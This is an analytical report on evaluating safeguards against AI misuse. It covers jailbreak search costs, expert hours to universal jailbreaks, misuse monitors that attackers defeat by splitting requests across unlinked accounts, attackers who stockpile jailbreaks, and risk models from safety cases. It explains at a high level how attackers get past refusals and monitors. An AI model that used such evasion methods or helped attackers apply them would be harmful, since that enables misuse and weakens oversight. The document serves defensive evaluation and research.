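If p and d are both 2%, the attacker has about a 50% chance of success. Without monitoring, the chance would be 87% after 100 tries, and the attacker would eventually succeed. Raising d to 5% lowers the chance to 29%. But if d is 2% and the attacker has four accounts that the provider treats as unrelated, the chance rises to 94%. A recovered share measured on a monitored service therefore needs to be reported with the number of accounts used.

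Detection is difficult. Brown and colleagues first tried a classifier that judged prompts one at a time. They measured how often it gave a higher suspicion score to a harmful prompt than to a harmless one, where 50% is chance. The rate was 71% for jailbreaks but only 60% for decomposition, and training on examples of the attacks raised the rates to 89% and 76%. They then kept each user's most suspicious prompts and had a larger model judge them together. For decomposition, this raised the larger model's rate from 71% to 86%.

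When Brown and colleagues set the monitor to catch 90% of attackers, only 13% to 19% of the users it flagged in their simulated traffic were attackers. A provider could use such flags to choose accounts for closer review, but banning everyone flagged would mostly punish innocent people.

The 2026 system from Brown, Bhargav and colleagues groups similar activity from different accounts and sends suspicious groups to a language model for review. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of attacks while blocking 1.47% of the harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false alarm rate. On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, that rate would wrongly block almost 15,000 of them. The system also caught repeated jailbreak attempts, because attackers reused variants of the same attack across accounts. The researchers say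 the system helps but doesn't solve the problem. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that when a provider can't link an attacker's accounts, monitoring requests alone can't reliably stop decomposition without blocking many legitimate users.

The share of attacks a monitor catches doesn't show how much help the attacker got before being caught. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues count an attack as caught if the monitor blocks any harmful request, even a late one. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) scores the timing of flags separately. Ten monitor designs caught between 78% and 96% of decomposed attacks, but their timing scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.50, and the design that caught the most attacks scored only 0.17 on timing.

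The useful measure of recovery is the share of tasks that the attacker finishes before the first effective block. A developer can estimate it by running the attack without account bans, recording every query, and then replaying the queries through its monitor, mixed with ordinary traffic. Tasks that finish after the block get credit only for what the attacker had obtained by then. This probably understates recovery a little, because a real attacker would react to the block. Outside testers can't replay traffic this way, but they can keep the same accounts throughout a test and report when each one was restricted.

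## Setting the attacker's effort and estimating its cost

The number of accounts is only one of the limits in an attacker budget. Testers need to fix at least seven, since changing any one of them can change the result:

| Limit | What the tester has to decide |
| --- | --- |
| Skill | Whether the attacker is a novice, an expert in the forbidden subject or someone experienced in breaking safeguards |
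| Hours | How long each person works, and whether that includes building tools |
| Money | How much the attacker can spend on using the model, on computing and on other people's help |
| Queries | How many attempts each request gets, and how many the attacker can make in total |
| Accounts | How many the attacker has, and whether the provider can link them |
| Access | Whether the attacker sees only what customers see or also knows how the safeguards work |
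| Enforcement | Whether the provider bans accounts and fixes weaknesses during the test |

Attackers can often replace one resource with another, for example by paying for more queries instead of spending time learning which attacks work. A result reported only in hours or only in dollars is therefore hard to interpret.

The time it takes to find a jailbreak depends heavily on the tester's access. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), testers from the AI Security Institute could read the reasoning of the model that screens conversations, knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and saw at once how the classifiers labelled each attempt. Real attackers have none of this access, so they would probably need longer to find the same jailbreak. Developers give testers this help to find as many weaknesses as possible before release, not to estimate how long a criminal would take.

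The model being tested can also change during a test, as it did in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, got access to the model on October 26 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. With the outer classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. A tester who named only "GPT-6.2 Astra" could have accurately reported either result, depending on when they tested and which safeguards were on.

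The number of queries affects how noisy the results are. OpenAI reports its jailbreak tests at several attacker budgets and expects more variation at high budgets, where grader errors matter more.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. The institute's experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model, using a publicly known weakness. In the second, they took more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack. The jailbreaks got the first model to comply with 98% of forbidden requests and the second with 89%, so a large difference in success doesn't explain the 40-fold difference in effort.

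The comparison covers only two models, though, and search times depend partly on luck. If each figure comes from a single search, and an expert is equally likely to succeed in any minute of it, a 42-fold difference in search time is compatible with true averages anywhere from nearly equal to 1,600 times apart. The better evidence of progress is that the second model required a new attack. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack.

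Biological misuse is also among the most heavily defended areas. For another model, the experts needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biology but only 10 minutes for a different kind of forbidden request. A developer who quoted the biology figure for its whole model would greatly exaggerate how hard the model is to attack. Times also varied between two recent models from different companies on the same kind of biological request, with one taking 30 minutes and the other roughly ten times as long. An open-weight model took 20 minutes.

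Greater capability alone doesn't make newer models harder to attack. In a public competition to attack AI agents, differences in models' general capability explained only about 10% of the differences in their robustness. The institute attributes most of the variation to how much work developers put into safeguards.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute more recently developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including ones where the model acts as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

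According to OpenAI, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, often within hours. Some allowed long agentic work such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to fix each one, but the institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

The "seven hours" reported in 2025 is for biology, while the "six hours" and "hours" reported in 2026 are for cybersecurity. The testers of GPT-5.6 also had inside information about its safeguards, so these figures don't show a trend.

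### Bounty hours and computing time

Participants in Anthropic's bug bounty for Claude Fable 5 spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If participants find one at a constant average rate, this result rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate above one per 333 hours. This figure and the institute's seven hours measure different things, so the larger number is not necessarily the stronger result.

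A bounty's total hours include the time of everyone who takes part. If 200 people spent five hours each, the total would be 1,000 hours, but nobody would have worked as long as the institute's experts did on the second model. Someone who gives up after an afternoon also doesn't build on what the previous participant learned. To make bounty hours comparable, a developer would need to publish how many people took part, how long the most persistent ones worked and what they had achieved before.

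Bounty rules also affect who takes part. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) criticizes Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants must sign confidentiality agreements, and the companies judge submissions by unpublished criteria. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that these rules keep some capable people away. Their evidence is thin, mostly comments on an online forum, but if they are right, the hours spent on these bounties underrepresent the attackers who matter most. Anthropic's separate program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no confidentiality agreement, but it doesn't pay, so it probably attracts a different group.

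Developers also automate the search for jailbreaks. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing time on an A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, the search would cost about $1 million.

OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of tasks based on real software vulnerabilities. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak tax was less than 1%. With the safeguards on, the attacker solved 10.0%. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, this fell to 0%.

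The 0% applies only to the attack that OpenAI had just blocked. Another search against the strengthened system might find a different one, and the institute's experts kept finding jailbreaks within hours, though they had inside information. Computing time therefore can't be converted into expert time at a fixed rate. An automated search can cover an enormous number of variations, but a person may notice a kind of weakness that nobody programmed the search to look for.

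### FAR.AI's search

Timm and colleagues measured effort in dollars. They collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online communities, and adapted them because companies tend to patch the exact versions that circulate publicly. Every attack uses one of 23 core strategies, which carry the forbidden request, and most attacks add other building blocks. More than 100 million combinations are possible, so FAR.AI tested a sample of 1,000 random combinations and another of 500 that one experienced tester had put together by hand. Both samples covered the 23 core strategies about equally.

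The attacks then went through three stages, with results counted separately for each of the five areas that FAR.AI's requests cover:

1. FAR.AI tried every attack on eight requests per area. An attack that worked on at least four of the eight advanced in that area.
2. It tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests from the area. Those that worked on at least half advanced.
3. It tried the survivors on all 72 requests in the area. An attack that worked on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak.

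The first stage alone took 60,000 attempts per model, and running every attack on all 360 requests would have taken nine times as many. Screening attacks this way rejects few effective ones when the graders are accurate. An attack that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing the first stage, but only a 64% chance if the graders miss a third of its successes, as they did in biology.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 |
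| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Timm and colleagues describe the expert's advantage over random search as roughly tenfold, based on the number of jailbreaks found. But the expert's sample was half the size, so the advantage per attack was larger. The expert succeeded 12 times as often on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures probably still understate what skill can add, because the expert hadn't adapted the attacks to any particular model.

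Across the ten combinations of these two models and the five areas, the success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. So a random search seems good enough to show where a weak model is weakest, but it is a poor guide to how quickly a skilled person could break the model.

FAR.AI's results also show that safeguards don't always improve with a new release. Random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 than for its predecessor, Grok 4.3.

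### How the search becomes a price

The simplest estimate is the average cost per jailbreak. FAR.AI divides what it spent testing a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which gives $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Multiplying each average by the number of jailbreaks found implies that the random search cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

But an attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost for a simulated attacker who takes attacks from the pool in random order. This attacker tries each one on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than four, and otherwise tests it on 103. The price is

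cost = price per attempt × attempts per attack × number of attacks tried × duplication factor

*Price per attempt* is the average fee for one request and its answer.

Every attack gets 8 attempts, and those that pass the first check get another 95. If 10% pass, the average *attempts per attack* is 8 + 0.10 × 95 = 17.5.

*Number of attacks tried* is the size of the pool divided by the number of universal jailbreaks the attacker could expect to confirm in it. Each attack counts toward that expected number in proportion to its chance of passing both checks, so a borderline attack may count as a third of a jailbreak. With 40 expected jailbreaks in a pool of 1,000, the number of attacks tried is 25.

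The *duplication factor* is higher when the successful attacks share many building blocks, and equals 1 when they share none. Timm and colleagues include it because ten versions of one attack expose a model less than ten different attacks.

If an attempt costs 5 cents and the duplication factor is 2, this invented example gives

$0.05 × 17.5 × 25 × 2 = about $44

Without the first check, the attacker would test every attack 103 times and pay about $258. FAR.AI's results show a similar saving. For Grok 4.5, the price in the median area is $925 without a first check, $122 when the check uses three requests and $164 when it uses eight. With 30 requests, the price rises to $323 because the check itself becomes expensive.

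### Why 103 requests

The attacker wants to know whether a jailbreak works on at least 75% of requests, but a small sample can be misleading. Timm and colleagues choose the sample size so that a jailbreak with a true success rate of exactly 75% has at most a 5% chance of passing the test, while one with a rate of 85% has at least an 80% chance.

The margin for error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, n. For a jailbreak at 75%, the pass mark must be 1.645 standard errors above 75%, because a normally distributed result exceeds its average by that much only 5% of the time. For a jailbreak at 85%, the pass mark must be 0.842 standard errors below 85%, so that 80% of results clear it. The two distances together have to fit into the 10-point gap:

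1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / n) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / n) = 0.10

Solving for n gives

n = ((1.645 × 0.433 + 0.842 × 0.357) / 0.10)² = 102.6

which rounds up to 103. Telling 75% from 80% would take 441 requests, and telling it from 95% only 21. The price rises roughly in line with this number, so a choice about statistical caution can change the dollar figure several-fold.

These error rates require a pass mark of 85 out of 103, but Timm and colleagues use 78 in the price formula, which is 75% rounded up. A jailbreak that works on exactly 75% of requests would reach 78 almost half the time instead of 5%. They reduce the success rates of borderline jailbreaks before this step, which lowers the chance to a little over a third. A simulated attacker who required 85 would have to search longer, so the published prices are somewhat low for the intended level of confidence.

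The 103 requests belong only to the simulated attacker. FAR.AI confirmed its own finds on the 72 it had in each area.

### Two prices for the same model

The two methods give quite different prices:

| Model | Average cost per find | Attacker who checks first, median area | Attacker who doesn't check first, median area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | $164 | $925 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | $393 | $3,300 |
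| Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

An attacker who stops at the first jailbreak pays more than the average cost of finding one, although the two should be about equal in a random search. If 63 of 1,000 attacks work, about one in 16 succeeds, and the first success also takes about 16 attacks on average.

The estimates differ partly because the $58 is for a jailbreak that is universal in any of the five areas, while the simulated attacker wants one for a particular area and tests it on more requests. The duplication factor also raises the simulated attacker's price, but it is questionable because an attacker who picks from a shuffled pool waits just as long for the first success whether the 63 successful attacks are nearly identical or completely different.

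The factor can also become very large. If all successful attacks count equally and each pair shares a fraction r of its building blocks, the factor for M successes is

1 + (M − 1) × r

With 63 successes and a 10% overlap, the number of attacks the attacker would need to try rises by a factor of 7.2, from 16 to about 114. With 18 successes and the same overlap, it rises from 56 to 150. A model with three and a half times as many weaknesses would therefore look only slightly easier to break.

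This may help explain a reversal in the results for Grok 4.5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists cyber as the cheapest area, at an average of $24. For the simulated attacker, cyber costs $206, more than any other area in which FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak, and chemistry is cheapest at $102. The ranking of areas within a model therefore changes with the method, although Timm and colleagues are right that the ranking of models stays the same under all their methods.

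The correction makes more sense for an attacker who expects patches. If 63 jailbreaks all depend on one trick, the developer can block them all at once, and the attacker has to start again. The average cost is a better guide to what an attacker would spend to find a first jailbreak on an unpatched service, while the number of distinct jailbreaks better indicates how long attackers will keep having one that works.

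Neither price includes the attacker's labour, replacement accounts or the cost of building the toolkit. FAR.AI says its figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not what anyone would pay for one. Labour could easily be the largest expense for Grok 4.5, because two hours of an expert's time would probably cost more than $58.

### What "more than $14,000" means

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it calculated a lower bound on the cost instead of an average.

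The reasoning uses a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If 3 in every 1,000 possible attacks were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none about 5% of the time. Finding none therefore rules out a higher share with 95% confidence. At a share of 3 in 1,000, an attacker would have to try about 333 attacks on average to find one, which FAR.AI estimates would cost $14,200.

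The bound grows with the number of attacks tested, even when the safeguards are equally strong. If FAR.AI had tried 100 attacks and found none that worked, the bound would have been about $1,400. With 10,000, it would have been about $142,000. The "more than $14,000" figure therefore mostly measures how far FAR.AI searched, though a reader who sees it next to "$58" could easily take both as measurements of the models.

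The $14,200 figure also doesn't vary by model. It is the same for every area without a find, including biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the models don't all cost the same to use. It also stays the same whether or not the attacker first checks each attack on a few requests, although that check otherwise changes the price a lot.

The "more than a hundredfold" gap between the models is therefore uncertain, although the strong models are clearly harder to break with these attacks. The gap is 245-fold if the bound is compared with Grok's average cost, 87-fold for the attacker who checks first and 15-fold for the one who doesn't. If it were calculated the same way as the average cost, the bound would be the total cost of the search divided by three. If searching GPT-5.6 Sol had cost $5,000, as it did for Gemini, the bound would be about $1,700, or 29 times Grok's average.

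Even if the true share were 3 in 1,000, the $14,200 would be an average cost, not a minimum. About one attacker in ten would succeed after spending $1,500 or less.

Account bans could raise the real cost. Trying 333 attacks on eight requests each means sending about 2,700 forbidden requests. If each had a 1% chance of getting the account banned, the attacker would lose about 27 accounts.

A better method could lower the cost much further. FAR.AI tested only static attacks, which the attacker fixes in advance, and left out methods that repeatedly change an attack in response to the model's behavior. Timm and colleagues say that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop improving, but were too expensive to run at this scale. The bound therefore doesn't cover the attacks that seem most likely to work on the two models it describes.

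### The universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol

On August 3, 2026, five days after FAR.AI launched the leaderboard, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that someone had used a universal jailbreak to get help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Gleave runs FAR.AI and worked on the leaderboard. Their article doesn't state how much effort the jailbreak took or who found it.

They may mean the AI Security Institute's jailbreaks, which fit the description. OpenAI described these in its system card on July 9, and FAR.AI tested the model in the week of July 13. If these are the jailbreaks they mean, the institute found them before FAR.AI's search, even though the article appeared after it. The only published measure of effort is that the institute often needed "hours".

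The institute's success is consistent with FAR.AI's result. OpenAI had worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before launch, so FAR.AI was testing a stronger service. The institute's experts could also see how the safeguards reacted and adapt their attacks, whereas FAR.AI used fixed attacks. Similarly, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after OpenAI had updated the safeguards.

But the two cases show why the $14,000 is not a good estimate of what a capable attacker would have to spend. At an assumed $200 an hour, it would buy about 70 hours of expert work. The institute, which had inside information, often needed less than a day. An equally skilled outsider would need longer, but the published figures don't show whether that means 20 hours or 500. Developers could find out by giving the same task to two teams of similar skill, one with inside information and one with an ordinary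 customer account.

### Attackers who wait

All of these estimates depend on attacks that someone was willing to use or report. The blog essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that this could make safeguards look stronger than they are. An attacker may do better to save a jailbreak, because using it helps the developer discover and fix it, and because it could be more useful later as models become more capable.

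The essay includes a simple model of this choice. The chance that an unused jailbreak still works halves every h months, and each doubling of the models' capability, which takes τ months, adds the same amount of value. The expected value of waiting t months, relative to using the jailbreak now, is

2^(−t/h) × (1 + t/τ)

The first part falls over time and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait:

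t = h / ln 2 − τ

If the formula gives a negative wait, the best wait is zero. The essay sets τ to 4.3 months, based on the research group METR's estimates of how quickly the length of tasks that AI can complete is growing. If a jailbreak has a half-life of three months, the attacker should use it almost immediately. With a half-life of six months, the best wait is about four months and raises the expected value by 22%. With a half-life of twelve months, the best wait is 13 months and almost doubles the expected value.

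So the argument depends heavily on how long an unused jailbreak lasts, and there is little evidence about that. The essay cites an estimate that secret software vulnerabilities survive for a median of about five years. Jailbreaks probably don't last that long, because companies replace their models every few months and the attack has to work on the replacement too. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI trained separate classifiers to monitor each model's internal activity, which could break some older attacks by accident. It also tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, but this helps only against attacks OpenAI already knows about, not ones an attacker has kept secret.

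The result also depends on how a jailbreak's value grows with capability. If the value doubled each time capability doubled, instead of rising by a fixed amount, an attacker with a half-life longer than 4.3 months should wait forever. Nobody would do that, so the model is better for showing the direction of the incentives than for predicting dates. The essay acknowledges that value could rise more slowly or more quickly than assumed.

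The model also treats using a jailbreak as a single event. In practice, an attacker may be able to use it quietly a few times and still have it next year, which leaves much less reason to wait. Saving it makes most sense for a large operation that the provider would probably notice.

Some attackers already use jailbreaks rather than saving them for later. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. These cases don't show whether better-funded groups are saving stronger methods. The essay calls it "reasonably likely" that some are, by analogy with governments and criminals who stockpile software exploits, but offers no direct evidence.

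Even if no one is hiding anything, many skilled people, such as professional exploit developers, may not bother with jailbreaks yet because the models can't do enough for them. They would start once the models became useful, and attacks could then improve quickly without any change in the safeguards. This seems more plausible in cybersecurity now than a year or two ago, given what the strongest models can do.

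Withholding mainly distorts estimates based on attacks seen in real use. It also distorts estimates from bug bounties to some extent, because participants can keep a jailbreak or sell it elsewhere. It is less of a problem with paid testers such as the institute's, who have no obvious reason to hold back. Developers can reduce the remaining uncertainty by hiring people with the skills that future attackers would have, even if those people have never attacked an AI model. Developers can also estimate the half-life directly by running old jailbreaks against each new model before adding fixes for those particular attacks.

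## Turning recovery and effort into an estimate of risk

A developer may know how much capability attackers can recover and how many hours it takes them. To judge whether a release is safe enough, it also needs to know how many people would spend those hours, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do.

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, Redwood Research and other organizations combined these quantities in one argument. They imagined a developer whose model could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards, and worked out how the developer could show that its safeguards lower the risk enough. Their figures are placeholders and don't describe any real model.

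### Stating the requirement before testing

The argument starts with the claim that the model, with its safeguards, adds no more than T in expected harm, measured for example in deaths or dollars a year. Clymer and colleagues define the attacker as a novice with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000, and they count an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer has to argue separately that the model adds no serious risk in other ways, such as by helping experts. That would be hard to show for today's strongest models, at least in cybersecurity.

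The AI Security Institute recommends a similar order in its principles for safeguard evaluation. The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under which assumptions. It then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessments and finally decides whether all this is enough. A developer that wrote the requirement after seeing the test results could pick one its safeguards already met.

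A vague requirement leaves the same freedom. Anthropic's 2025 standard for Claude Opus 4 called for safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". A tester can't tell whether a model meets this standard without knowing whether "persistent" means ten hours of work or a thousand.

### From hours to expected harm

Next, the developer measures the effort needed to evade the safeguards:

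1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents the path to harm.
2. Members of a red team, paid to act as attackers, try to get the model to fulfill the requests in any order they like. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the helpful-only model's answer.
3. The developer plots the requests each person fulfilled against the time they spent, then combines the curves and extends them.

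The developer tells red team members when it would have banned them but lets them continue, because constant bans would leave them little time to look for jailbreaks. It then adds the time that getting a new account would take. A second team estimates this time by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the second team can't use.

The results go into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model:

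| Symbol | Meaning | Who estimates it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | Expected number of attempts a year | Threat experts |
| D | Expected damage per successful attempt | Threat experts |
| f(t) | How the time people are willing to spend on an attempt varies | Threat experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance that an attempt of length t succeeds without the model | Threat experts |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with the model and no safeguards | Threat experts, from capability tests |
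| Q | Harmful requests a novice makes per day when nothing is blocked | Threat experts, from capability tests |
| E(r) | Total time spent evading safeguards to fulfill r requests | Red team |

The yearly risk is the number of attempts, times the damage, times the chance of success averaged over how long people persist:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The uplift is this risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk without the model, which uses p_none. (The paper prints p_pre in the second calculation, but its definitions call for p_none.)

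Safeguards enter through the chance of success, p_post:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Suppose a novice needs 90 answers and makes three requests a day. With nothing blocked, this takes 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, the novice has the same chance of success after 90 days as they would otherwise have had after 30. In this model, safeguards slow misuse, and the risk falls because people give up. If 40% of novices would persist for a month but only 5% for three months, the safeguards stop seven-eighths of the novices who would otherwise have got all 90 answers.

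Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the risk model and say that some are false, though a developer can choose conservative inputs. Two of the six are that the AI model affects risk only through the time an attempt takes and that the number of attempts is fixed. The formula can also account for measures outside the AI model, such as better protection of hospitals or power grids, which would lower D or the chance of success.

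### Four groups of attackers

A simpler invented example uses four groups of attackers instead of the curves. It keeps the earlier recovery curve, where the ceiling is 80 and a free open-weight model scores 30. Each group's chance of success rises in proportion to the share of the closed model's advantage the group recovers.

| Hours for evading safeguards | Attempts a year | Success without the closed model | Success with full access | Advantage recovered | Extra successes a year | Extra successes if the jailbreak is public |
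| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 0% | 0 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 1% | 5% | 0% | 0 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 20 | 5% | 20% | 60% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 25% | 50% | 64% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1,124 | | | | 2.4 | 10.2 |

Without the closed model, four attacks succeed each year, one from each group. Full access to the model would add 17, but with the safeguards it adds 2.4. At $10 million per successful attack, the extra harm is $24 million a year instead of $170 million.

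The calculation uses the share of the model's advantage because the recovered share also counts help attackers could get from the open-weight model. Using the recovered share from the same curve would give 4.1 extra successes instead of 2.4.

What attackers can do without the model also depends on other companies. Timm and colleagues point out that people blocked by one model's safeguards can look for another that will help. If a rival's model is nearly as capable and easier to jailbreak, strong safeguards on this one prevent less harm than the example suggests.

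### When a jailbreak becomes public

The last column of the table assumes that one of the 100-hour attackers posts a universal jailbreak online and that anyone can use it with almost no effort. This raises the extra harm from $24 million to $102 million a year. About three quarters of the new total comes from people with ten hours or less, who gained nothing from the closed model before the jailbreak was posted.

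The red team's estimate of 100 hours could still be correct, but only one person had to spend those hours, and E(r) is now close to zero for everyone else.

Publicity could also attract new attackers. Another 1,000 one-hour attempts a year, each with a 0.64% chance of success, would add 6.4 successes and bring the total to 16.6. Clymer and colleagues leave out this effect when they simulate the release of a jailbreak, so their simulation could understate the harm.

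Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks accounts for whether a technique has been shared. A public technique gets the highest discoverability score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Anthropic may also raise the overall rating if it has no quick fix.

### Detection and repair

Publishing the jailbreak adds 7.8 successes a year in the example. If attacks happen at a steady rate, a jailbreak that works for two days adds 0.04 successes, and one that works for six months adds 3.9.

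For slow projects, even this probably overstates the harm from a two-day jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues simulated novices who start attempts at random times. Once a universal jailbreak appears in the simulation, everyone progresses as fast as they would with an unrestricted model, starting from the chance of success they had already reached. With the paper's example inputs, the risk took three months to exceed the limit.

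The imagined developer promises to correct any dangerous deployment within one month, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. That is soon enough in this simulation, but it would be too slow if attackers could cause serious harm within days. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem. Some cyberattacks may be among them, because an attacker who gets a working exploit can keep it after the developer fixes the jailbreak.

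The paper's treatment of repairs has a similar problem. The developer retrains its safeguards on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. During tests it also retrains them after every three requests a red teamer fulfills, because it assumes a novice can't use more than three answers a day. But a novice who expected a fix could ask a month's worth of questions in one evening. They couldn't ask about problems that hadn't come up yet, so the fix would still hamper work that needs a lot of troubleshooting.

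Risk also depends on how long the developer takes to notice a jailbreak. A one-day repair helps little if attackers have already used the jailbreak for five months. Besides running a bug bounty, Anthropic has hired contractors to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks. These methods are more likely to find a jailbreak that many people share. But ten people who quietly use one for six months get about 1,800 person-days of access, more than the 1,000 that 500 people get from using a public one for two days.

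This is why the imagined developer keeps its red team working after release and lets it search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them, as an attacker could. The developer updates the risk estimate as results come in and acts before the estimate exceeds T.

### Poorly known inputs

Nobody has good figures for the number of attackers or how long they persist. Attackers publish little about their operations, and victims often hide attacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks that estimate risk from the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. Nine security experts estimated how AI would change these factors for a ransomware attack on a smaller company. They disagreed far more about numbers of attackers and damage than about probabilities, partly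 because a probability can't exceed 1. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet.

Some conclusions hold despite this uncertainty. If every group in the example made ten times as many attempts, the extra harm would be ten times as high, but the safeguards would still prevent 86% of the harm that full access would add. This percentage depends more on the mix of attackers. If the 1,000-hour group made 40 attempts a year instead of four, it would fall to 68%.

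Even 86% may not be nearly enough. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimated that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) would add about $68 billion a year in cyber harm. To keep that harm below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public access gives them. They chose many of the inputs themselves, including how much each kind of restricted access reduces harm, and call the percentage illustrative. An audit would need measured rates for jailbreaks, false identities, stolen accounts and attacks that monitors miss, and some of these may not be public. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set a limit for biological weapons.

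The number of attempts may also depend on the model. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) assumed that if AI could coach people through the laboratory work and planning, the share of science graduates who would attempt an attack in a given year would double. The safety case holds the number of attempts fixed.

### Red teams and real attackers

Clymer and colleagues try to make the red team stronger than the novices it represents. They suggest hiring people with a record of evading safeguards, paying them bonuses for success, and excluding anyone who would profit from a release because they own shares in the developer. Red team members can also start with the easiest requests, while a real attacker needs particular answers at particular times.

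These choices probably exaggerate what a typical novice could do alone. But the claim in the safety case is only that red teamers are more competent than novices on average. One unusually skilled or lucky person is enough to find a jailbreak that becomes public, and among thousands of users, someone may well do better than everyone on a small red team. Continued testing after release reduces this problem if the developer learns of the jailbreak soon after attackers do.

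Existing tests also provide only part of the effort estimate. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organization GovAI, notes that current evaluations mostly cover model-level safeguards and leave gaps in coverage of access controls and monitoring after release.

### Rare, very large harms

In the invented example, every successful attack does $10 million of damage. If one in 100 successes by the 1,000-hour group did $10 billion instead, the closed model with its safeguards would cause one extra disaster of this kind about every 156 years. The expected extra harm would still more than triple, from $24 million to $88 million a year. Publishing the jailbreak would then almost double the harm rather than quadruple it, because the group behind the disasters had already found its own way past the safeguards. A guess about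 a few capable attackers can therefore change which safeguards look most worthwhile.

Righetti's estimates for biology take this form. Without further safeguards, AI coaching would raise the yearly chance that an individual or a very small group causes an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a 90% range for the higher figure of 1,200 to 305,000. Experience would do little to narrow this range, because even at a 1% yearly risk there is a 90% chance that ten years pass without such an epidemic.

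Cyber estimates can depend mainly on common crimes. Phishing and other such crimes account for about 73% of Anterola and colleagues' total, though largely because of how they divided up existing losses. They also leave out the effect of AI that helps defenders, which they believe is most mature against these crimes.

### Why write the numbers down

A developer that relies on expert judgment instead of a risk model because the ranges are so wide must still make assumptions about how many people would try and how often they would succeed when it decides whether to release. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing the numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree. Righetti asked six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records to replace his inputs with their own. Their median estimate was 8,000 expected deaths a year with AI coaching, compared with his 14,000, and their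 range was about as wide as his.

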